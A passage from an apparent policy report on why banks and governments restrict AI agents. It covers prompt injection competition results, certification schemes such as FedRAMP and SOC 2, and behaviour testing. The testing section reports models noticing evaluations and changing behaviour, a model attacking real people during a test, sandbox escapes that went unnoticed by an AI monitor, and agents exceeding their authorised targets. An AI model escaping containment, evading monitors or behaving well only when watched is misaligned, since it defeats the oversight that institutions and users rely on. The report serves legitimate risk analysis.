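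Attackers can also save effort by reusing successful attacks. In the 2026 competition, one template, with only minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

The absence of known victims is weaker evidence than it seems. The competition rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's answer, and more than 8,000 attacks succeeded. Logs of the agent's actions might reveal such an attack, but they are often too long for people to check. An employee whose assistant skipped an email without saying so would probably blame themselves or the sender.

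The tests show that a capable attacker can hijack an agent, but they are weak evidence of how often one will. That uncertainty is a reason to start by assessing how much damage a hijacked agent could do. An employer can reasonably accept a 1% attack success rate for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but refuse the same rate for one that can pay invoices.

### China's notices against OpenClaw

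China restricted the AI agent OpenClaw months before the break-ins at Hugging Face. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check the software and possibly remove it.

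OpenClaw, an agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, manages email, calendars and travel check-ins. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the concern is that the agent needs broad access to a user's files and can communicate with the outside world. It also reads incoming email, which gives it all three parts of the dangerous combination, so China's ban closely matches a real risk.

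The authorities seem to have wanted OpenClaw to spread, but not on computers that hold state or bank records. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all launched compatible tools, and a district of Shenzhen was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications. OpenClaw's foreign origin was therefore probably not the main objection.

A national cybersecurity body also issued guidelines for using the agent more safely. It advised users to run the official version, give it as few permissions as possible and keep it away from the open internet. It also advised them not to run it from an administrator's account, add extensions that ask for passwords or switch off its logs. An office that applied these limits on access and credentials strictly could have kept the tool and removed much of the danger. But a ministry with thousands of computers may find it easier to check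 that the software is absent than to check that everyone has configured it well. China also planned trials of standards for trustworthy agents, which could eventually give it a more precise basis for approval.

### Outside agents in customer accounts

In October 2026, several large US banks were restricting customers' own AI agents. Axios reported that customers typically give an agent their username and password and ask it to do something in their account. Most banks require people to log in themselves. Bank executives feared what an agent might do with a customer's login, particularly if the customer had let it buy things or move money.

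According to Axios, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents entirely. A Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026), adds that Citigroup forbids them to log in or make transactions. Bank of America limits their access to deposits and is working out who is liable when an AI authorises a payment. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents" and said the bank does not allow outside agents internally either.

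A shared password is a poor way to authorise an agent because it lets the agent do everything the customer can, and the bank cannot see who typed it. One executive told Axios that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got in by itself. It may also be unclear who should pay for a mistake. A banking source told Reuters that a transaction made with credentials the customer had shared could not count as unauthorised, according to EconoTimes' *UBS CEO Says Bank Bars External AI Models From Client Transactions* (2026).

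There is little evidence that agents have already gone rogue in customer accounts. Anonymous sources told Axios that some agents had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks can't reliably count unauthorised actions if they can't tell them from authorised ones.

The most useful change would be a better way to identify agents. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, supports the restrictions until agents can carry verifiable credentials. These would let an agent prove which customer had authorised it, what it was allowed to do and within what limits. Shikiar has an interest in their adoption because his organisation is developing standards for them, but his reasoning is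 sound. If a customer had authorised an agent to pay only one electricity bill, the bank would know this and could refuse anything else.

However, credentials would not show that the agent was safe. A properly authorised agent can still read a malicious web page and pay the wrong person, up to the limit the customer set.

Most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it. This stops an agent from transferring money, the harm the executives emphasised, but it does less to protect privacy. An agent that reads bank statements, browses the web and sends messages still has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send the data out.

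UBS announced a similar limit on 27 October. Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said the bank does not let external models act for clients and mentioned the risk that they might manage accounts or move deposits. He evidently does not object to AI in general, since UBS had 560 AI applications in use by the middle of the year, 92% more than a year earlier. One of its tools automatically handles about a fifth of transaction-screening alerts. EconoTimes notes that UBS has not explained how the limit applies to models it gets from its technology partners.

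Banks also have a commercial reason to dislike agents that move deposits. An agent that shifted idle cash to whichever bank paid the most interest could be good for the client and expensive for UBS. Evidence that the agent was safe would not remove that objection, so the ban may not reflect a judgement about how reliable the models are.

### Limits on banks' own staff and agents

Goldman Sachs' October 2026 guidance limited Anthropic's Claude Code and tools from Microsoft's GitHub to engineers, who make up about 12,000 of its 47,000 employees. Traders and bankers had been using the tools to track client trades, model market moves and prepare written material. In July, the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised this kind of amateur programming, according to State of AI.

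A coding agent on a trading desk has the same access as its user, including access to client information. An engineer's code normally goes through review and testing before it reaches an important system, but a trader's script may not. The limit makes sense as a way to keep unreviewed code out of daily business. It is less suited to preventing prompt injection, because an engineer's agent also reads code and documents written by strangers.

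Goldman has not published its review of productivity and risk. The agents may have been unsafe for untrained staff to use, or they may have cost too much for what traders produced with them. Staff who combine trading and engineering kept access, and everyone can still use the in-house assistant. Goldman apparently concluded that most of its employees should not have a coding agent, not that the agents were too dangerous for the bank.

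The most precisely targeted limits apply to agents that banks build and run themselves. Reuters reported in November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening their controls, according to banking and industry sources:

- **Access.** Banks are separating agents from critical systems and keeping records out of their reach.
- **Duration.** They are limiting how long an agent can keep working. This leaves less time for an error to grow, though an agent can send an email or delete a file in seconds.
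- **Credentials.** They are giving agents fewer passwords and permissions, and managing those permissions alongside their employees'.
- **Test environments.** They are isolating tests from the systems they use for daily business.
- **Shutdown.** They are planning how to keep operating if they have to switch an agent off.

| Restriction | Risk it names | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
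| China, OpenClaw, March 2026 | Cyberattacks and leaks through an agent with broad access | The tool, on office devices | The tool elsewhere |
| US banks, customers' agents, October 2026 | Actions the customer did not authorise | Access, or the power to make transactions | Read-only access at many banks |
| UBS, external models, October 2026 | Models managing accounts or moving deposits | The power to act for clients | AI that UBS runs itself |
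| Goldman Sachs, coding agents, October 2026 | Unspecified risk, along with productivity | The tool, for most staff | Engineers' use and the in-house assistant |
| US banks, their own agents, November 2026 | Agents escaping their controls | Some access, working time and credentials | The agents |

Only China's notices and Goldman's guidance take away a tool, and Goldman's applies to only part of its staff. The other measures mostly leave the technology in use and limit the harm it can do. That approach fits the test evidence better than a total ban would, because a low but uncertain failure rate is tolerable when each failure does little harm.

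### Incidents as a cause of restrictions

The bank restrictions may not have been a response to the Hugging Face incident, although all of them came to light within about four months of it. *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) presented the incident as a warning to banks within days, although it had not affected the financial industry directly. But banks were adopting agents quickly in 2026 and customers were starting to send their own, so new restrictions were likely that autumn anyway. China's notices came four months before the incident, which shows that an institution could have sufficient reason to act without it.

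A better way to judge a restriction is by whether it addresses what went wrong. Blocking customers' agents would not have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping a test, and the banks gave a different reason for blocking them, that agents were already logging in to accounts. Goldman's limit by job title doesn't address what went wrong in the incident either. Isolating test environments and keeping passwords away from agents address it directly.

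Reuters' sources also describe the controls on internal agents as a reaction to the OpenAI incident, after which several banks set up teams to examine their own systems. Although the sources are anonymous, their account and the close match between the controls and the failure make this the best-supported case of an incident causing a restriction on agents.

Sources disagree about whether the incident also made institutions less willing to use AI. One of Reuters' sources said it had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. The security and technology professionals whom Tredger consulted thought it had changed how companies talk about agents without reducing their enthusiasm. They were speaking about businesses in general, and several of them work for companies that sell security products. Both accounts could be true if banks are holding back the newest models while continuing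 to build agents on older ones. UBS's count of AI applications can't show whether the incident slowed adoption, because it stops at the end of June, a few weeks before Hugging Face found the intruder.

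## What security certification and government authorisation examine

The US Senate approved Copilot Chat partly because it ran in a government cloud and met federal security requirements, and the Pentagon approved ChatGPT after months of security testing. Both decisions relied on assurance schemes developed for ordinary cloud services, such as file storage and email. They examine how a supplier protects data much more closely than what a model does with it.

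### The parts of an assurance scheme

Most schemes have the same five parts:

1. **A standard** sets out what the supplier has to do. It might require the supplier to close employees' accounts promptly when they leave.
2. **An assessor**, usually an outside firm, checks whether the supplier does it.
3. **Evidence** supports the assessor's findings. The assessor might pick 25 people who left last year and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed.
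4. **A decision** follows, such as an accountant's opinion, a certificate or an official's authorisation.
5. **Monitoring** continues afterwards, because a supplier that passed in March may have changed its systems by June.

The supplier usually chooses and pays the assessor. This gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, since an unhappy supplier can hire someone else next year. But assessors need a professional licence or accreditation, which they could lose by approving bad work.

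A product that passes a security assessment can still leak data, and the customer bears that risk. In government, a named official accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorisation. In a private company, whoever approves the purchase accepts it, often without writing down what the risk is.

### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

Businesses commonly ask an AI supplier for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the supplier decides which others to include. The supplier also describes the system it wants the accountant to examine and designs its own controls. A Type 1 report covers whether those controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because it covers whether they worked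 over a period of months.

A buyer has to check which products and headings the report covers. The supplier can also leave out its contractors' controls, provided the report makes this clear. If an app's supplier did this, customers would learn little from the report about a contractor like Fireworks AI, which exposed conversations with Notion's assistant.

An AI system that produces invented quotations could still pass an assessment of processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data accurately. The accountant judges the system against the supplier's own commitments, and AI suppliers generally warn customers that their models make mistakes.

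ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company identifies its risks, decides how to treat each one and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. It is evidence that the company has a working process for managing security, but two certified companies may accept very different levels of risk.

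ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, assign responsibility for the systems, and manage them from design to retirement. It is the only one of these schemes written specifically for AI, but like the others, it examines management. The standard sets no maximum success rate for prompt injections, so a company could test its agent, find that 5% succeed, record a decision to accept that rate and keep its certificate.

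### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services for US government agencies so that each agency does not have to start its assessment from scratch. Under its older process, Rev5, a supplier usually needed an agency to sponsor it. The supplier then described hundreds of controls in a long security plan and paid an accredited assessor to check them.

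In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster process called 20x. Suppliers provide measurable evidence of results, much of it automated, instead of written descriptions. For example, a supplier would show that all its users log in with a second factor that is hard to steal, rather than explain its login policy. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says in *AI in Action* (2025) that the new process also removes the need for an agency sponsor.

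In August 2025, FedRAMP created a fast track for AI assistants (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a product needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and a guarantee that anything a model learned from a customer's data would stay with that customer unless the customer agreed otherwise. The supplier also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or win a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. None of the criteria covered accuracy, prompt injection or the actions an agent might take.

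ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the fast track, and OpenAI planned to complete the lowest level of approval by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three AI approvals in January. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for software developers had reached the next level, Moderate.

FedRAMP opened 20x to all suppliers in the summer of 2026 and will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications in June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). It also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes A to D. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that by November, Perplexity had become the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full new rules. ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for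 Government held a lower Class B certification. Anthropic had begun the process, but certification would not settle its dispute with the government.

In practice, monitoring used to involve little more than periodic scans for software flaws, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Suppliers must now report every quarter on major changes, flaws they have decided to accept, and incidents and what they learned from them.

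FedRAMP complains in *What's Changing in 2026* that far too many people took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. It now calls its own decision a certification. An agency still has to read the evidence, decide whether the service suits its data and authorise the use itself.

### The Pentagon's Impact Levels

The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP with Impact Levels, which depend on how sensitive the data is. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data and requires stronger separation from customers outside government. Level 6 covers secret information. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, assesses the cloud service. An official responsible for a particular system then authorises the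 service for use in that system.

The table compares these schemes with the known ways in which assistants leak data or do harm.

| Risk | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | FedRAMP | Impact Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats customers' text | Only if the report includes confidentiality or privacy | Partly, through rules on data use | Partly, through rules on training data | Yes, for products on the AI fast track | Partly, through separation |
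| A fault or break-in at the supplier | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| A court demands records | Deletion practices at most | Deletion practices at most | No | Deletion practices at most | Deletion practices at most |
| An assistant shows a colleague too much | Mostly the customer's job | Mostly the customer's job | Mostly the customer's job | Mostly the agency's job | Mostly the department's job |
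| Prompt injection | No set test | No set test | A process for managing the risk, but no pass mark | No criterion in the AI fast track | No set test, though the Pentagon may add its own |
| Unwanted agent actions | No set test | No set test | A process for managing the risk, but no pass mark | No criterion in the AI fast track | No set test, though the Pentagon may add its own |

Ordinary security controls still help with the last two risks. If a supplier limits access and keeps good logs, a hijacked agent can reach less and an investigator can find out what it did. But two products with identical certificates could differ widely in how often they follow hidden instructions. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, the worst model followed them 17 times as often as the best.

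### ChatGPT Mil, February to August 2026

The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT went through more than the standard checks. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, promising to run the product in an authorised government cloud, keep the department's data there and not use that data to train its public or commercial models. DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon's own announcement did not address data leakage or factual errors.

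A defence official told Tucker that controlled unclassified information "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers had to build a separate environment. This separation addresses some of the known leaks. The 2023 fault that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats could not have shown a soldier's chats to the public if the two systems shared no servers. A similar fault inside the military version could still show one soldier's chats to another.

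Tucker also spoke to a former defence official who had helped test models for the platform. According to the official, DISA builds the environment, which includes finding computing power, tracking users and their permissions, and preparing data. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The supplier pays neither agency, which removes the usual conflict of interest. But both belong to a department whose leader had ordered every member to start using AI immediately, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

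The search for ways out is the part of this process most relevant to agents, but Tucker does not give its results. The NSA may have found that the model rarely tried to exceed its limits, or that the environment contained it when it tried. An official could reasonably approve the product in either case, but only the first result would be evidence about the model.

As of 16 June, the launch was due in "early July", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). It came on 31 August, roughly eight weeks late. The reason for the delay isn't public. An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which came to light in July, could have led to more tests, but ordinary engineering problems could have done so too. At the least, the department did not insist on meeting the promised date whether or not the product was ready.

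ChatGPT Mil launched at Impact Level 5 with chat, file uploads, folders for long projects and customised assistants, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* adds that it has an "Offline Search" feature. If this searches a stored collection instead of the live web, it would remove one way for data to leave, though a stored page can still contain hidden instructions.

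Even at Impact Level 5, some kinds of unclassified data are restricted on the platform. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) approved GenAI.mil in January for controlled unclassified information but excluded personal information, health information and anything classified. The Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), issued in July, requires a privacy assessment and separate approval for each use of personal or health data, whatever accreditation the platform has. The Air Force's earlier chatbot had similar limits at the same level and also excluded export-controlled data, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*.

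A Marine could therefore ask ChatGPT Mil to summarise a controlled maintenance report but would need separate approval to upload a colleague's medical file. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the product could help with human resources work, which involves a lot of personal information, so users could overlook this requirement.

The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, has said that Impact Level 5 certification makes the tools on GenAI.mil "secure for operational use". That claim is too broad, because certification is good evidence that the environment can hold sensitive data, but not that the assistant will resist malicious instructions in a document. In the same announcement, the department said that Gemini's connection to Google Search makes its answers more reliable. It may well do so, but it also brings text written by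 strangers into a system that holds sensitive files.

One authorisation can also cover tools that did not exist when the official signed it. Under the Marine Corps' July rules, a tool built on an approved platform needs no further cybersecurity review if it stays within the platform's authorisation. This saves much repeated work, but an agent that reads incoming email and changes records can carry very different risks from one that drafts a travel form on the same platform.

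### Supplier contracts

A contract gives weaker assurance than an audit because it records what a supplier promises, and nobody may have checked whether the supplier does it. For example, a customer usually cannot see whether the supplier deleted a file on time.

Many customers do not get the promise in writing. In a survey by Cisco (2026), 81% of organisations said their generative AI suppliers were transparent about how they use data, but only 55% required clear contract terms on who owns it. At least 26% of organisations, nearly a third of those that called their suppliers transparent, therefore did not require such terms. Cisco's summary says the terms also cover responsibility and liability, but the body of its report mentions usage rights and intellectual property, so it is unclear how many organisations had settled who pays for a leak.

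Customers could apparently get tighter limits on how their data is used if they asked, since Cisco found that 79% believed their suppliers would adjust contracts or settings to provide them. Cisco also found that 96% considered outside privacy certifications important in choosing a supplier, but this doesn't show that they read what the certificates covered.

A guarantee can also pay out less than the customer loses. Suppose an employer buys 10,000 accounts at $300 a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, or $3 million. If a breach cost the employer $4.99 million, the average IBM reported for 2026, the employer would still lose about $2 million after the supplier paid the full $3 million. The employer would also have to prove that the supplier broke the contract. Still, the risk of losing $3 million gives the supplier a reason to be careful, as Akerlof's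 account of guarantees would predict.

### Rules for banks

In guidance from June 2023, the three main US federal bank regulators set out what a bank should do at each stage of a relationship with a supplier: plan, investigate the supplier, negotiate a contract, monitor performance and prepare for the relationship to end. The bank can use SOC reports and ISO certificates as evidence, but it should consider whether they cover the service it is buying, and it should also look at the supplier's own contractors. The bank remains as responsible for an activity it hands to a supplier as for one it carries out itself.

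The guidance does not have the force of law, although bank examiners use it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is binding. It requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to specify where the supplier stores and processes data. For critical functions, the bank and its supervisors must have the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving it.

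These rules explain why a bank might block a public chatbot before forming any view of the model. An employee who opens a personal account bypasses the investigation, contract and monitoring that the rules require. The rules also make an in-house portal attractive, because the bank can go through the process once for each supplier and control everything staff send.

Model risk rules are closer to a test of whether the tool works. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance that defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. The agencies wanted banks to have each model tested by people who had not built it, and to keep comparing its results with what happened. If a model came from an outside supplier, the bank was to ask for the supplier's test results and check that the model worked for the bank's own purposes.

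An assistant that scores loan applications easily fits the 2011 definition of a model, but one that drafts emails arguably does not. A bank therefore first has to establish whether a given assistant counts as a model under the rules now in force. If it does, the bank might test it on 500 suspicious transactions that staff have already investigated and see how often it reaches the same conclusion. Such a test provides evidence of what trust researchers call ability, which a security certificate hardly covers. If the rules don't apply, the bank may approve the assistant based only on its supplier's security.

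### Certificates after a change of model

A certificate normally applies to a service or a company, so it usually remains valid when the supplier replaces the underlying model. A SOC 2 report describes a past period, but the supplier can still rely on it for a model introduced the following week, until the next report. An ISO certificate remains valid as long as the company keeps managing its systems as the standard requires.

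FedRAMP used to make suppliers ask permission before a significant change. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), it began to let them give notice instead in February 2026. The notice a supplier must give depends on the kind of change, as set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

- **A new model in an approved AI service.** If the change does not expose federal data to new services, the supplier has to tell agencies only within 10 business days after finishing it. The notice must include any new risks the supplier has identified.
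- **A new AI capability that treats federal data differently.** Examples are training on that data or connecting another company's service. The supplier must announce its plans at least 30 business days in advance and confirm them at least 10 business days in advance. It should bring in an outside assessor where the change needs human judgement.

These categories suit data leakage well because they depend on where the data goes, but they suit agents less well. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target and GPT-6 Astra never did. Replacing Sol with Astra would greatly reduce the risk of an agent exceeding its instructions, yet it could count as a minor change because the data would go to the same place. A change that increased this risk would get the same notice, unless the supplier recognised the new risk and judged it serious enough to reclassify the change.

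In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. This was only weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous attack, according to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The certificate still applied because it had never been a judgement on a particular model. The same issue will soon arise with ChatGPT Mil, which launched with GPT-5.4 Terra. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon.

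FedRAMP has a reasonable case for its change. When suppliers had to wait for permission, they had a strong incentive to build a separate government version, and agencies waited longer for improvements, including security improvements. An agency that wants more control can ask its supplier to give advance notice of new models and keep the old one available for a time, so that the agency can repeat its own checks before switching. It would have to negotiate these terms itself, because the certificate does not require them.

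### Whether certification lifted the bans

There is good evidence that government institutions needed certification before they would lift some restrictions. A March notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees how US agencies protect sensitive information, prohibited staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to environments that lacked the right approval. Officials could not lawfully ignore this rule, even if staff wanted access sooner. The Senate's memo on Copilot also relied on federal security requirements, and the Pentagon held back ChatGPT Mil until it was accredited.

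Certification can be necessary for adoption without being the reason for it. FedRAMP's fast track admitted products that agencies already wanted, so demand influenced which products were certified first. The House had committed to using AI before its Copilot tests began. In the private sector, Cisco's combined measure of outright bans and limits on what staff could enter fell from 28% to 7% in a year. Cisco attributes the fall to experience showing that blanket bans were hard to enforce and poorly suited to how people use AI, and does not credit certification.

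The sceptical view is that a certificate mainly shifts responsibility away from the official who approves a product. FedRAMP's warning about blanket acceptance suggests that many officials treated its approval as if someone else had taken the risk. Formally, the risk was still theirs, but a certificate can protect an official's career. After a leak, an official who approved a certified product can point to the certificate rather than having to defend a personal judgement.

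This protection can improve decisions or make them worse. In the earlier example, a fearful official banned a worthwhile tool because its expected loss of $200,000 (a 2% chance of losing $10 million) exceeded the $100,000 of benefit the official counted. If a certificate lets the official discount the loss by 60%, to $80,000, the official correctly approves the tool. If the certificate removes 90% of the blame, the same official will approve tools with up to a 10% chance of loss, although the institution should refuse any above 5%. In both cases the decision changes even if the certificate contains no new information about the tool.

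The two views therefore apply to different risks. Certification often led to product changes that addressed data leakage, such as separate servers, no training on customers' data and regular outside checks, and these gave institutions good reason to relax their bans. The same certificate gave officials much the same protection from blame over prompt injection and unwanted actions, but with far less evidence that the product could handle those risks.

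## What behaviour tests and independent audits could add

An institution that restricts agents needs to know how often a particular system would do something harmful in its offices. Behaviour tests can provide an estimate, which security certificates don't. Testers give the agent a task, add a trap such as a hidden instruction, and record what it does. Independent auditors can then check whether the developer ran its tests properly and reported them honestly.

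### How many trials an answer takes

Even a perfect test result leaves some risk. Suppose testers show an agent 300 documents that contain hidden instructions, and it obeys none of them. If each trial is independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. It is smaller still at higher rates, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After *n* trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*.

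If an office's assistant reads a million outside documents a month and one in 100,000 is hostile, it meets 120 attacks a year. If the assistant has passed 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1.2 successful attacks a year. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. Testers would need 36,000 trials without a failure to lower it to one a century. The true number could be much lower than these limits.

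Every trial in a prompt injection test has to contain an attack. If about one ordinary document in 100,000 is hostile, testers who only replayed ordinary documents would need about 30 million to include 300 attacks. A pilot with 100,000 documents would include only about one. If staff use an assistant for a few months without trouble, that is weak evidence that it resists prompt injection, even if it is good evidence that the tool is useful.

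A buyer also needs to know how many times the supplier ran a test. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. A supplier that ran that test five times would have a 72% chance of at least one clean run, which it could publish without mentioning the others. An outside auditor with access to all the results could prevent this.

### Why a clean result may not hold

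The 3/*n* bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Adaptive attacks have beaten some published defences more than 95% of the time. If real attackers did as well, at least 114 of the 120 attacks in the example would succeed. Testers should therefore be free to adapt their attacks, and should report how much time and computing power they had.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, a model's weaknesses were apparently concentrated in particular tasks. If testers try 30 similar attacks on each of ten tasks, the 300 trials are in the worst case only as informative as ten, and the upper bound would be about 26% instead of 1%.

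The result can go out of date if the supplier changes the model, or if the institution connects a new tool or rewrites the agent's instructions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

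Finally, the test may not resemble the workplace. A test mailbox might contain 20 tidy messages, while an employee's has ten years of forwarded threads, attachments and newsletters. An agent that copes well with the test mailbox could lose track of whose instructions it is following in the real one.

### Models that notice a test

Test results are also less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

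A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. A more worrying figure comes from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

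In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and only the 4% of runs in which it suspects nothing show how it would behave at work. Only 12 of 300 clean trials would then be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 22%. Bringing it back to 1% would take around 7,500 trials. This estimate is too pessimistic if the model is equally suspicious during real work, because it would then behave equally well there.

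A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often concluded from faulty reasoning that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes the scenario isn't real. Test awareness is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a clean result than to doubt a failure.

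Realistic tests are harder for an AI model to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make the data and tool responses in a test realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. An institution has an advantage because it can build tests from its own old documents. It can also plant harmless attacks in the assistant's daily work, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails.

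Institutions could rely less on tests if they could reliably catch bad behaviour as it happened. But AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while another AI system monitored their actions but not their reasoning.

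凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, escaped the least protected sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring isn't useless, but the escapes it missed are a reason not to depend on one AI system to watch another.

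### Sources of test evidence

Government institutes can test models before customers get them, as AISI does in Britain. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. These institutes have no product to sell, but they mostly study dangers such as cyberattacks, so they are unlikely to find out whether an agent would pay the wrong invoice at a particular bank.

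Independent evaluators outside government do similar work, and what they can conclude depends on their access. In March 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy and other materials, according to METR (2026). For a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

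The most detailed published results come from developers' own system cards and similar documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), for example, has sections on external safety testing and on whether the model detects when it is being evaluated or deliberately underperforms. These documents are limited because the developer chooses which tests to run and report.

A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This makes it easier to see which assumption, if false, would invalidate the whole argument.

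Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows this pattern. It argues, among other numbered claims, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with four others. The report also lists limitations, including that models may notice evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

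Anthropic's argument mostly concerns catastrophic harm, which the company considers more likely to come from its own internal use of its models. A bank could accept every claim and still not know how often the same model would misfile a contract. The bank would need a safety case for its own use, though it could use some of Anthropic's evidence.

A safety case can also become outdated as models improve. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests whether a model can work out its own situation and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't deceive its developer successfully, and the paper makes this argument for the Gemini models of the time. The argument stops working once a model passes. Gemini 4 Argon's remark about its readers suggests that newer models are getting better at working out their situation,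 so future safety cases may have to depend more on how models behave and on the controls around them.

### Audit proposals and commitments

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims using information the public cannot see. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would also examine the whole company, because a developer can test a model well and still have poor control over how its staff use it.

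They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about a particular system.
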